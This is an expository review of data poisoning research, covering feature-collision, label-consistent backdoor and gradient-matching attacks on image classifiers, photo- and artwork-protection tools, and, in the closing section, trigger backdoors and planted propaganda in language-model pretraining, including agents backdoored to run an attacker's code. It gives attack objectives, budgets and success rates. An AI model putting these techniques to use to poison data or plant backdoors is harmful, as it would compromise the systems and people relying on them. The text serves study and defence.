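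The pixels moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the network's last feature layer the shift was about as large as that average distance. The frozen layers amplified the change, as they do with an adversarial example. Koh and Liang also noticed that the attack pushed the training image in a direction in which the data vary little, which made the classifier overfit in that direction. This resembles the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder as the training set grew.

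The sign steps, the projection and the requirement that changes be invisible all come from adversarial examples, and Koh and Liang call their attack the training-set counterpart of Goodfellow and colleagues' method. The gradient through training has a different origin, and they point out that their attack is mathematically equivalent to an earlier one on support vector machines, which had needed visible changes. To their knowledge, nobody had previously shown that invisible changes to training images could mislead an otherwise accurate neural network.

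### Colliding with a target

If a small change in pixels can move an image a long way inside the network, an attacker can also choose where to move it. Shafahi and colleagues do this with an objective that has two terms:

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output of the network's next-to-last layer. The target $t$ is the unaltered test image that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The base $b$ is an ordinary image from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to $t$. The first term pulls the poison $p$ towards the target in the network's representation, the second keeps it close to the base in pixels, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

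Suppose the target is a fish and the base is a dog. The poison looks like the dog, so a person labels it "dog", but the network represents it almost exactly like the fish. Before retraining, the poison is an ordinary adversarial example, because the clean network would classify it as a fish. Retraining with the label "dog" shifts the decision boundary until the poison is on the dog side. A last layer with weights $w$ gives the poison and the target scores that differ by at most $\|w\|\,\|f(p)-f(t)\|$, so the target fish is likely to end up on the dog side too.

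On Koh and Liang's task, adding one poison succeeded for all 1,099 test images. The retrained model gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, while its accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The perfect success rate partly reflects the task, because the last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit any poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that attacks on retrained last layers do not generally succeed every time.

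The attack failed when all the layers were retrained with a single poison, this time a frog image altered so that its features nearly matched those of an aeroplane image. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's features stayed close to those of other aeroplanes. Adversarial training also uses adversarial examples with their correct labels, and here training on one removed the weakness that the poison relied on.

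To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from different base images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. The attack then made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. For aeroplanes and frogs, it succeeded for 53% of random targets and for 70% of the aeroplanes the network had been least sure about. But blending at 30% opacity can change a brightness value by up to 76 of the 255 steps, far more than the usual budgets allow. The victim was also a small network with 74.5% accuracy that started from trained weights rather than random ones.

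Feature collision borrows gradient steps on pixels from adversarial examples, along with the requirement to stay close to an ordinary image. It differs in that the attacker tries to match the representation of one particular image and relies on the victim's retraining to cause the mistake.

The attacker also has to know $f$. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses victims whose network the attacker hasn't seen. Its attack crafts poisons using several models at once, a technique already common in black-box evasion attacks. It surrounds the target with poisons, so that the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs. If a linear layer puts every poison on the dog side, it puts the target there too. This arrangement, called a convex polytope, constrains each poison less than requiring it to match the target exactly.

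### Triggers on images that are hard to learn from

Early backdoor attacks pasted a pattern onto images and gave them the wrong label, which a person checking the data could notice. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first tried pasting the pattern only onto correctly labelled images from the attacker's chosen class. This hardly worked on CIFAR-10. Even with the pattern on a quarter of the class's training images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. Training does little to link the pattern to "bird" when the network can already recognise the bird from the rest of the picture.

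Their solution was to make the chosen images hard to classify from their content. They ran an ordinary PGD attack on each image to raise the loss of a separate, already trained model, as Fowl and colleagues later did with whole training sets. They then added the trigger and kept the correct label $y$, so the victim model learns to rely on the trigger. At test time, adding the trigger to an image from any other class makes the model predict $y$.

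With 75 altered images, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten classes. The $\ell_2$ limit on the perturbations was 300 for pixel values from 0 to 255, or about 1.18 for values from 0 to 1, and all the images the researchers inspected still matched their labels. The victim model's accuracy on clean images did not appear to change. During training, its loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger but stayed high when the researchers removed it, which is good evidence that the model relied on the trigger.

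They computed the perturbations on adversarially trained models because large perturbations computed this way tend to make an image look like another class. An altered picture of a bird might contain strong signs of a cat, and the victim model has to learn to predict "bird" despite them. It faces the same conflict at test time, when the trigger appears on a real cat.

Two comparisons support this explanation. In the first, the researchers made images hard to classify by blending two classes with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic pictures. This worked less well, possibly because the blends were blurry and had few clear features of any class. In the second, they added random noise before the trigger. A little noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it, perhaps because a network trained on featureless images learns to follow the trigger only when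 an image has no other features.

Almost everything about the perturbation comes from adversarial examples, including the budget, PGD and transfer from a crafting model. The attack still beat the version without perturbations when the crafting model had a different architecture and training dataset from the victim's. The new idea is to use the perturbation to make an image harder to learn from, so that the victim learns the trigger instead. The trigger, a pattern in one corner of the image, comes from earlier backdoor research. Random cropping and flipping during training made it almost useless, but Tsipras and colleagues restored the effect by repeating the pattern in all four corners.

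### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled image

Clean-label poisoning rules out adding the target to the training data with the wrong label, but Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found that other images can have nearly the same effect on training. They alter $P$ images of the class that the attacker wants the model to choose, so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target $x^t$:

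$$\min_{\delta}\;1-\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^t,y^{\text{adv}}),\;\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\right)$$

The label $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The weights θ come from one network trained on clean data and stay fixed. Unlike the feature collision objective, this objective involves the weights of every layer, so it accounts for how the early layers will respond to the poisons.

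A first-order approximation shows why the directions matter. After a training step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of the training loss, the loss on the target with its wrong label, $L_{\text{adv}}$, becomes

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta L)\approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive, and a small training step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned, training reaches a point where the attacker's loss has zero gradient. This does not guarantee that the model will misclassify the target. The attack enforces alignment at only one set of weights, but the alignment seems to carry over to the rest of training. When they trained a ResNet-18 on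 poisoned data, the average alignment stayed positive throughout, while on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

The method made targeted poisoning possible on full-sized ImageNet. Changing 0.05% of the training images by up to 8/255 caused a ResNet-18 trained from random weights to give the attacker's label to eight of ten targets. With one training run per target, this 80% success rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Making the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison, which unrolls training steps.

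Geiping and colleagues also compared the objectives on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with 1% of the data poisoned and perturbations limited to 16/255. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5% and feature collision 1.25%. Feature collision reached 52.5% on a six-layer network with a looser limit, so depth seems to matter a great deal.

The success of these attacks also depends on details of the victim's training. In one test, poisons that always worked against a victim trained on unmodified images succeeded only 32.5% of the time when the victim randomly cropped and flipped its training images. Including the same transformations in the attack raised the rate to 91.25%. Geiping and colleagues tried one target against Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains classifiers on uploaded data, with a much larger perturbation limit of 32/255. The trained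 classifier ranked the attacker's label first in one of five training runs and among the top five in all of them.

Gradient matching takes its pixel budget, projected steps, random restarts and use of a crafting model from adversarial example attacks. Its objective is new, because the attacker changes pixels to control the gradient with respect to the network's weights instead of controlling the network's output.

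The poisons were hard to filter out. Geiping and colleagues altered 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class, and then discarded the 500 images in that class that an outlier detector ranked as most unusual. This removed 248 poisons on average, while random removal would have caught about 200. Differentially private training reduced the attack's success below 15%, but it also lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a statistical test that did detect gradient-matching poisons on CIFAR-10.

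### The attacks under common conditions

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because the researchers used different networks, budgets and training methods. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials per test with randomly chosen targets. Tom Goldstein, one of the researchers, had helped to develop both feature collision and gradient matching. The hidden-trigger backdoor in the table combines two earlier ideas, in that its poisons collide with images that carry a trigger but do not show the trigger themselves.

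| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimiser, cropping and flipping | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Victim is a ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Changes limited to 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Earlier layers trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
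| Victim's architecture differs from the crafting model's | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

(The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for the convex polytope.) Most of these changes make the test more like ordinary practice, and every attack fails badly under at least one of them. Flipping the target photograph left to right reduced feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%. This matters for an attacker who wants a system to miss a physical object, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice.

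However, the 1% figure for the label-consistent backdoor understates how well the attack can work. Schwarzschild and colleagues put the trigger in one corner of the image. Tsipras and colleagues had already reported that cropping and flipping defeat that version, and that putting the trigger in all four corners solves the problem.

Schwarzschild and colleagues set fixed conditions for future comparisons. In one test, the attacker may change 500 CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255, and the victim trains from scratch. Averaged over three architectures, the four attacks in the table succeeded between 0.7% and 2.7% of the time. Gradient matching averaged 26%, with 45% on the architecture used to craft the poisons and 8% on VGG11, an older design. Geiping and colleagues later raised the average to about 41% by crafting the poisons on six networks that covered all three architectures. The earlier poisons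 therefore transferred poorly partly because they were crafted on a single model.

No attack was best in every setting. Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of the convex polytope attack, succeeded in 85% of trials on CIFAR-10 when the victim retrained only the last layer of a network known to the attacker. Its success rate fell to 8.5% on networks the attacker hadn't seen.

The benchmark's results also cast doubt on the usual practice of stating an attacker's budget as a share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the label-consistent backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

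A small share of the dataset can be a large share of one class. Gradient matching takes all its poisons from the class that the attacker wants the model to choose. The smaller budget that Geiping and colleagues reported for ImageNet was 0.05% of the dataset. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so that budget is about 640 images, or half of an average class. Few outsiders control that much of a class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled 10% of one ImageNet class would have 0.01% of the dataset, a fifth of the budget that Geiping and colleagues used.

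Geiping and colleagues note that some target images and class pairs are easier to poison than others, and that the same poisoned dataset may work in one training run and fail in the next. An attacker who needs one particular image misclassified may therefore have a lower chance of success than the average rate, while one who can choose among many targets may have a higher chance. Most of this evidence still comes from standard image collections, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) finds that researchers have tested few poisoning attacks under realistic conditions.

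## How far poisoning research descends from adversarial examples

The targeted and backdoor poisoning attacks of 2017 to 2020 took many of their methods from attacks on trained models, but by then researchers had been poisoning classifiers for about a decade. Whether adversarial examples were a precursor depends on the kind of poisoning, and on whether "precursor" means any earlier discovery or only one that later researchers built on.

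### Attacks on training data before 2013

Spam filters and malware detectors keep learning from samples that their human opponents send. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker usually can't alter an existing training database but can often add to it, for example through honeypots, which are decoy systems that collect malware. Security researchers therefore had a reason to study poisoning even without any interest in invisible changes to images.

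Biggio and Roli place the earliest poisoning attacks between 2006 and 2010. Newsome and colleagues misled a system that generates signatures for recognising malware. Nelson and colleagues attacked the SpamBayes filter with junk mail full of ordinary words. This counts as clean-label poisoning, because the messages were correctly labelled as spam. Rubinstein and colleagues fed junk traffic to a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like.

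Over the same years, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues drew up a classification of attacks that researchers still use. It separates attacks that influence training from those that only manipulate the inputs of a finished system. It also classifies attacks by whether they aim to slip something past the system or make it unusable, and by whether they aim to make particular inputs fail or any inputs. The scheme covered both availability and targeted poisoning before Szegedy and colleagues published their adversarial images.

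Biggio, Nelson and Laskov then used gradients to compute a poison. Their victim is a support vector machine that tells two handwritten digits apart. The attacker copies a training image from one class, gives it the label of the other class, and changes its pixels to maximise the retrained classifier's loss on a separate validation set:

$$\max_{x_c}\;\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\left(0,\;1-y_k\,f_{x_c}(x_k)\right)$$

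Here $x_c$ is the poison and $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier trained with the poison included. A validation digit adds nothing to the sum if its score is at least 1 on the correct side. It adds 0.6 if the score is 0.4 on the correct side, and 1.5 if the score is 0.5 on the wrong side.

To follow the gradient, the attacker must know how moving the poison changes the trained classifier. A support vector machine's boundary depends only on some of its training points. As long as a small move of the poison doesn't change which points those are, the boundary shifts smoothly, and the attacker can compute the shift by solving a system of linear equations. The attacker moves the poison a small step along the gradient, updates the classifier, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

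Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on three pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the wrong label alone did. The attack changed the images visibly. For example, a 7 labeled "1" gradually lost its bend until it resembled a 1. The only constraint was that the poisoned image could not move too far from the other data, because the loss of a linear classifier could otherwise grow without bound.

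In a conference talk in October 2025, Biggio showed a slide headed "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!", referring to the year Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at a conference. The slide describes their finding as an independent rediscovery, made while they were trying to interpret what deep networks do. Biggio has a stake in who came first, but the publication dates support him. They support him even more clearly on poisoning than on evasion, because the attack on support vector machines was published a year before either group's paper on misleading trained models.

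Researchers also extended the poisoning work on support vector machines to neural networks separately. Back-gradient poisoning, which descends from the 2012 attack, obtains the attacker's gradient by running the training procedure in reverse. Biggio and Roli call the resulting poisons "adversarial training examples", so the vocabulary of adversarial examples had spread to this line of work by then.

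### A trigger that anyone can see

Backdoor attacks on deep networks have a separate origin. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a company that pays someone else to train its network or downloads a trained one. A malicious supplier can paste a small pattern onto some of the training images, change their labels and train as usual. In their best-known demonstration, a network that reads traffic signs mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed-limit sign.

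The attack needs no gradient with respect to the pixels, no perturbation budget and no crafting model. The sticker can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, because the victim in this scenario never inspects the training data. Gu and colleagues distinguished their attack from adversarial examples, which they compared to bugs in an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor is something the attacker puts there.

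Research on adversarial examples was a precursor to backdoor poisoning as a whole only in the sense that it was published earlier. A network learns to associate a sticker with a label in the same way as it learns to associate a beak with a bird, and backdoors would work just as well if networks had no adversarial examples. The label-consistent backdoors of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry are an exception, because they used PGD, a method for generating adversarial examples, to make correctly labelled images hard to learn from, so that the network would rely on the trigger.

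### What later poisoners borrowed

The table compares these early attacks with some of the later image poisons.

| Attack | Limit on visible change | Gradient steps on pixels | Separate crafting model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned support vector machine (2012) | No | Yes | No | No |
| BadNets (2017) | No | No | No | No |
| Feature collision (2018) | Penalty on size | Yes | No | Yes |
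| Label-consistent backdoor (2019) | Yes, apart from the trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient matching (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisons (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autoregressive noise (2022) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Poisoning researchers were already using gradient steps on training data in 2012, so they did not need adversarial examples to think of them. They more clearly borrowed the limit on visible change. Before 2013, an attacker had little reason to expect that an invisible change to an image would affect an accurate classifier. Once researchers knew that it could, they could alter a photograph and keep its label correct, as clean-label attacks on images require.

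The people who designed these attacks acknowledge that they built on adversarial examples. Koh and Liang, like Feng and colleagues, presented their poisons as training-time counterparts of adversarial examples, and Fowl and colleagues titled their paper "Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons". They also used the relabelling experiment to explain their results, so they drew on the theory of adversarial examples as well as the method for making them.

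Adversarial examples are therefore a precursor, in the full sense of the word, to clean-label poisoning of images. Given the SpamBayes attack, the term would be too strong for clean-label poisoning in general.

Availability poisoning descends only partly from adversarial examples. Its aim and the two-level formulation of the problem are both older. But Fowl and colleagues ran an ordinary evasion attack on a training set, and Huang and colleagues obtained error-minimising noise by reversing a sign in the objective of adversarial training. Autoregressive noise keeps only the perturbation budget and the correct labels, and it works about as well, so this family of poisons does not depend on adversarial examples, even though they led researchers to it.

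### Protecting photographs and artwork

The same methods reached the public as tools for people who post pictures online. A face-recognition system turns each photograph into a list of features and compares them with the stored features of known people. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) slightly changes a user's photographs so that a feature extractor represents them like pictures of somebody else. A system that learns the user's face from these photographs learns the wrong features, and should then fail to recognise the user in a new, unaltered photograph. Shan and colleagues reported a protection rate above 95%, and above 80% when the system also had some unaltered photographs of the user.

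Technically, this is close to feature collision, except that here the poisoner is the person in the picture.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that such protection can't last. A user alters a photograph once, before publishing it, and it must then mislead every system that anyone trains on it. A company can wait for a better feature extractor. It can also run the publicly available protection tool on its own photographs and train on the results with the correct names, which teaches the system to ignore the changes. The paper showed that both approaches work against Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey. Unlike an evasion attacker, who can try another method when one stops working, a user can't change photographs that a company has already collected.

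*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) protects artists against image generators that imitate their style. It perturbs a painting so that the generator's image encoder represents it as a work in another style, while a person still sees the original. A generator fine-tuned on the altered paintings then learns the other style under the artist's name. Shan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 artists and reported that Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time in normal conditions. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that simple steps such as enlarging the pictures with off-the-shelf software removed much of the protection that Glaze and similar tools provided.

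Nightshade, from the same group as Glaze, is meant to deter companies from collecting pictures without permission. For instance, it perturbs a picture of a dog so that the encoder represents it as a cat, but keeps the caption "dog". A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a large image generator. So few are enough partly because a generator's training set, though enormous, contains relatively few pictures of any single concept.

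*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) attacks this protection. It uses ordinary pictures run through the public tools to train an autoencoder to estimate the pattern that a tool adds. It can then subtract any pattern it finds from a picture. LightShed detected Nightshade-altered pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed enough of the perturbation to make them useful for training again.

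All three protective tools descend directly from adversarial examples. Each takes a gradient through a known encoder, limits the visible change and relies on transfer to a model that the user has never seen. The same method makes them easier to counter, because a public tool that computes perturbations on a fixed encoder tends to produce recognisable patterns, and anyone can generate enough examples to train a filter. The tools may still help an artist, since a company has to know about them and make the effort to remove their effects.

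### Poisoned text

The claim that poisoning research descends from adversarial examples is hardest to support for language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The next token therefore serves as the label, and whoever writes a document supplies both the input and the labels. An attacker who can publish a web page again controls the labels and hardly needs any mathematics. Text also has no equivalent of moving every pixel by 8/255, because each token comes from a fixed list.

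Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind at the time for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of training text per weight. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which ordinary text was followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write normally until it encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish.

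Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the generated text, which rises as the text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse writing. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

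The same pattern appeared in models fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned examples. Clean photographs do counteract an availability poison, because they show the same kinds of object without the noise.

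Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisons before the defender inspects the data and the model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had made much the same argument about altered photographs.

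A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train the resulting models as agents that carry out commands on a computer. In response to the trigger, a backdoored agent issues a command that would run the attacker's code. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent did this at least once in 32 attempts at the same request, so their figures are higher than the chance of success on a single attempt.

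| Model size (weights) | Trigger that can occur naturally in a request | Rare trigger that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and tests of their ordinary abilities did not reveal a backdoor. The attack needed far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% here means about 500,000. In a single training run with about 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests. The figure of 250 therefore describes one simple behaviour measured before any further training, and does not establish a general threshold.

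Larger models are not always more vulnerable to poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that praised one company over a rival, with no trigger. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 65 million weights preferred the praised company 18.6 percentage points more often, and a model with 1.3 billion weights 19.0 points more often. After clean instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, the increase fell to 7.4 points in the smaller model and 2.6 points in the larger one.

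The two studies differ in model size, later training and measure of success, so they don't directly contradict each other. The trigger may also matter, because clean training can change how a model compares two companies but rarely changes a behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set if an attacker posted it as comments on web pages. They did not post anything on real sites, but simulated the process on archived pages. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for quality and language. The product is 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large open training set. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

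Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poisons made of gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Compressing a picture can destroy an image perturbation because the perturbation depends on exact pixel values. A false claim in plain English can survive rewording because its effect depends on what it means, which rewriting usually keeps.

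All these attacks plant a particular behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the counterpart of availability poisoning, a general loss of quality. They found that a language model's relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, roughly follows a power law in the poisoned share $s$ of the training tokens:

$$\Delta \approx C\,s^{a}$$

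The share of poisoned documents therefore matters here, and a fixed number of them does less damage as the training set grows. If training reached the exact minimum of a smooth loss, the exponent $a$ would normally be 2. The poison would shift the weights in proportion to $s$, but the clean loss would rise only in proportion to $s^2$ because it is flat at its minimum. The measured exponents are not whole numbers and change with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is due to rare examples, which account for much of what a model learns. Their formula for the shift in the weights contains the same inverse Hessian that Koh and Liang used.

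Halder and colleagues mention Szegedy and colleagues' work and several explanations of adversarial examples, and call poisoning "a different but related failure mode". That is a fair description for language models. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both trace the idea of a backdoor to 2017 work by Chen and colleagues on poisoned training data. Both teams' poisons combine a trigger with a chosen response, much as BadNets did. Neither team computes a perturbation or needs a crafting model, so the method behind this kind of poisoning does not descend from adversarial examples. The two lines of research do share a researcher, Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break early defences against adversarial examples and worked on both poisoning studies.

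Souly and colleagues cite one exception, by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who used gradients to optimise the poisoned text. Their model learned particular responses to particular prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in its training data. This resembles gradient matching on images, where the poisons teach a network to misclassify a picture that it never sees during training. Developers can find plainly written poisons by searching the training data for the trigger and the unwanted response, but that search would miss these optimised ones.
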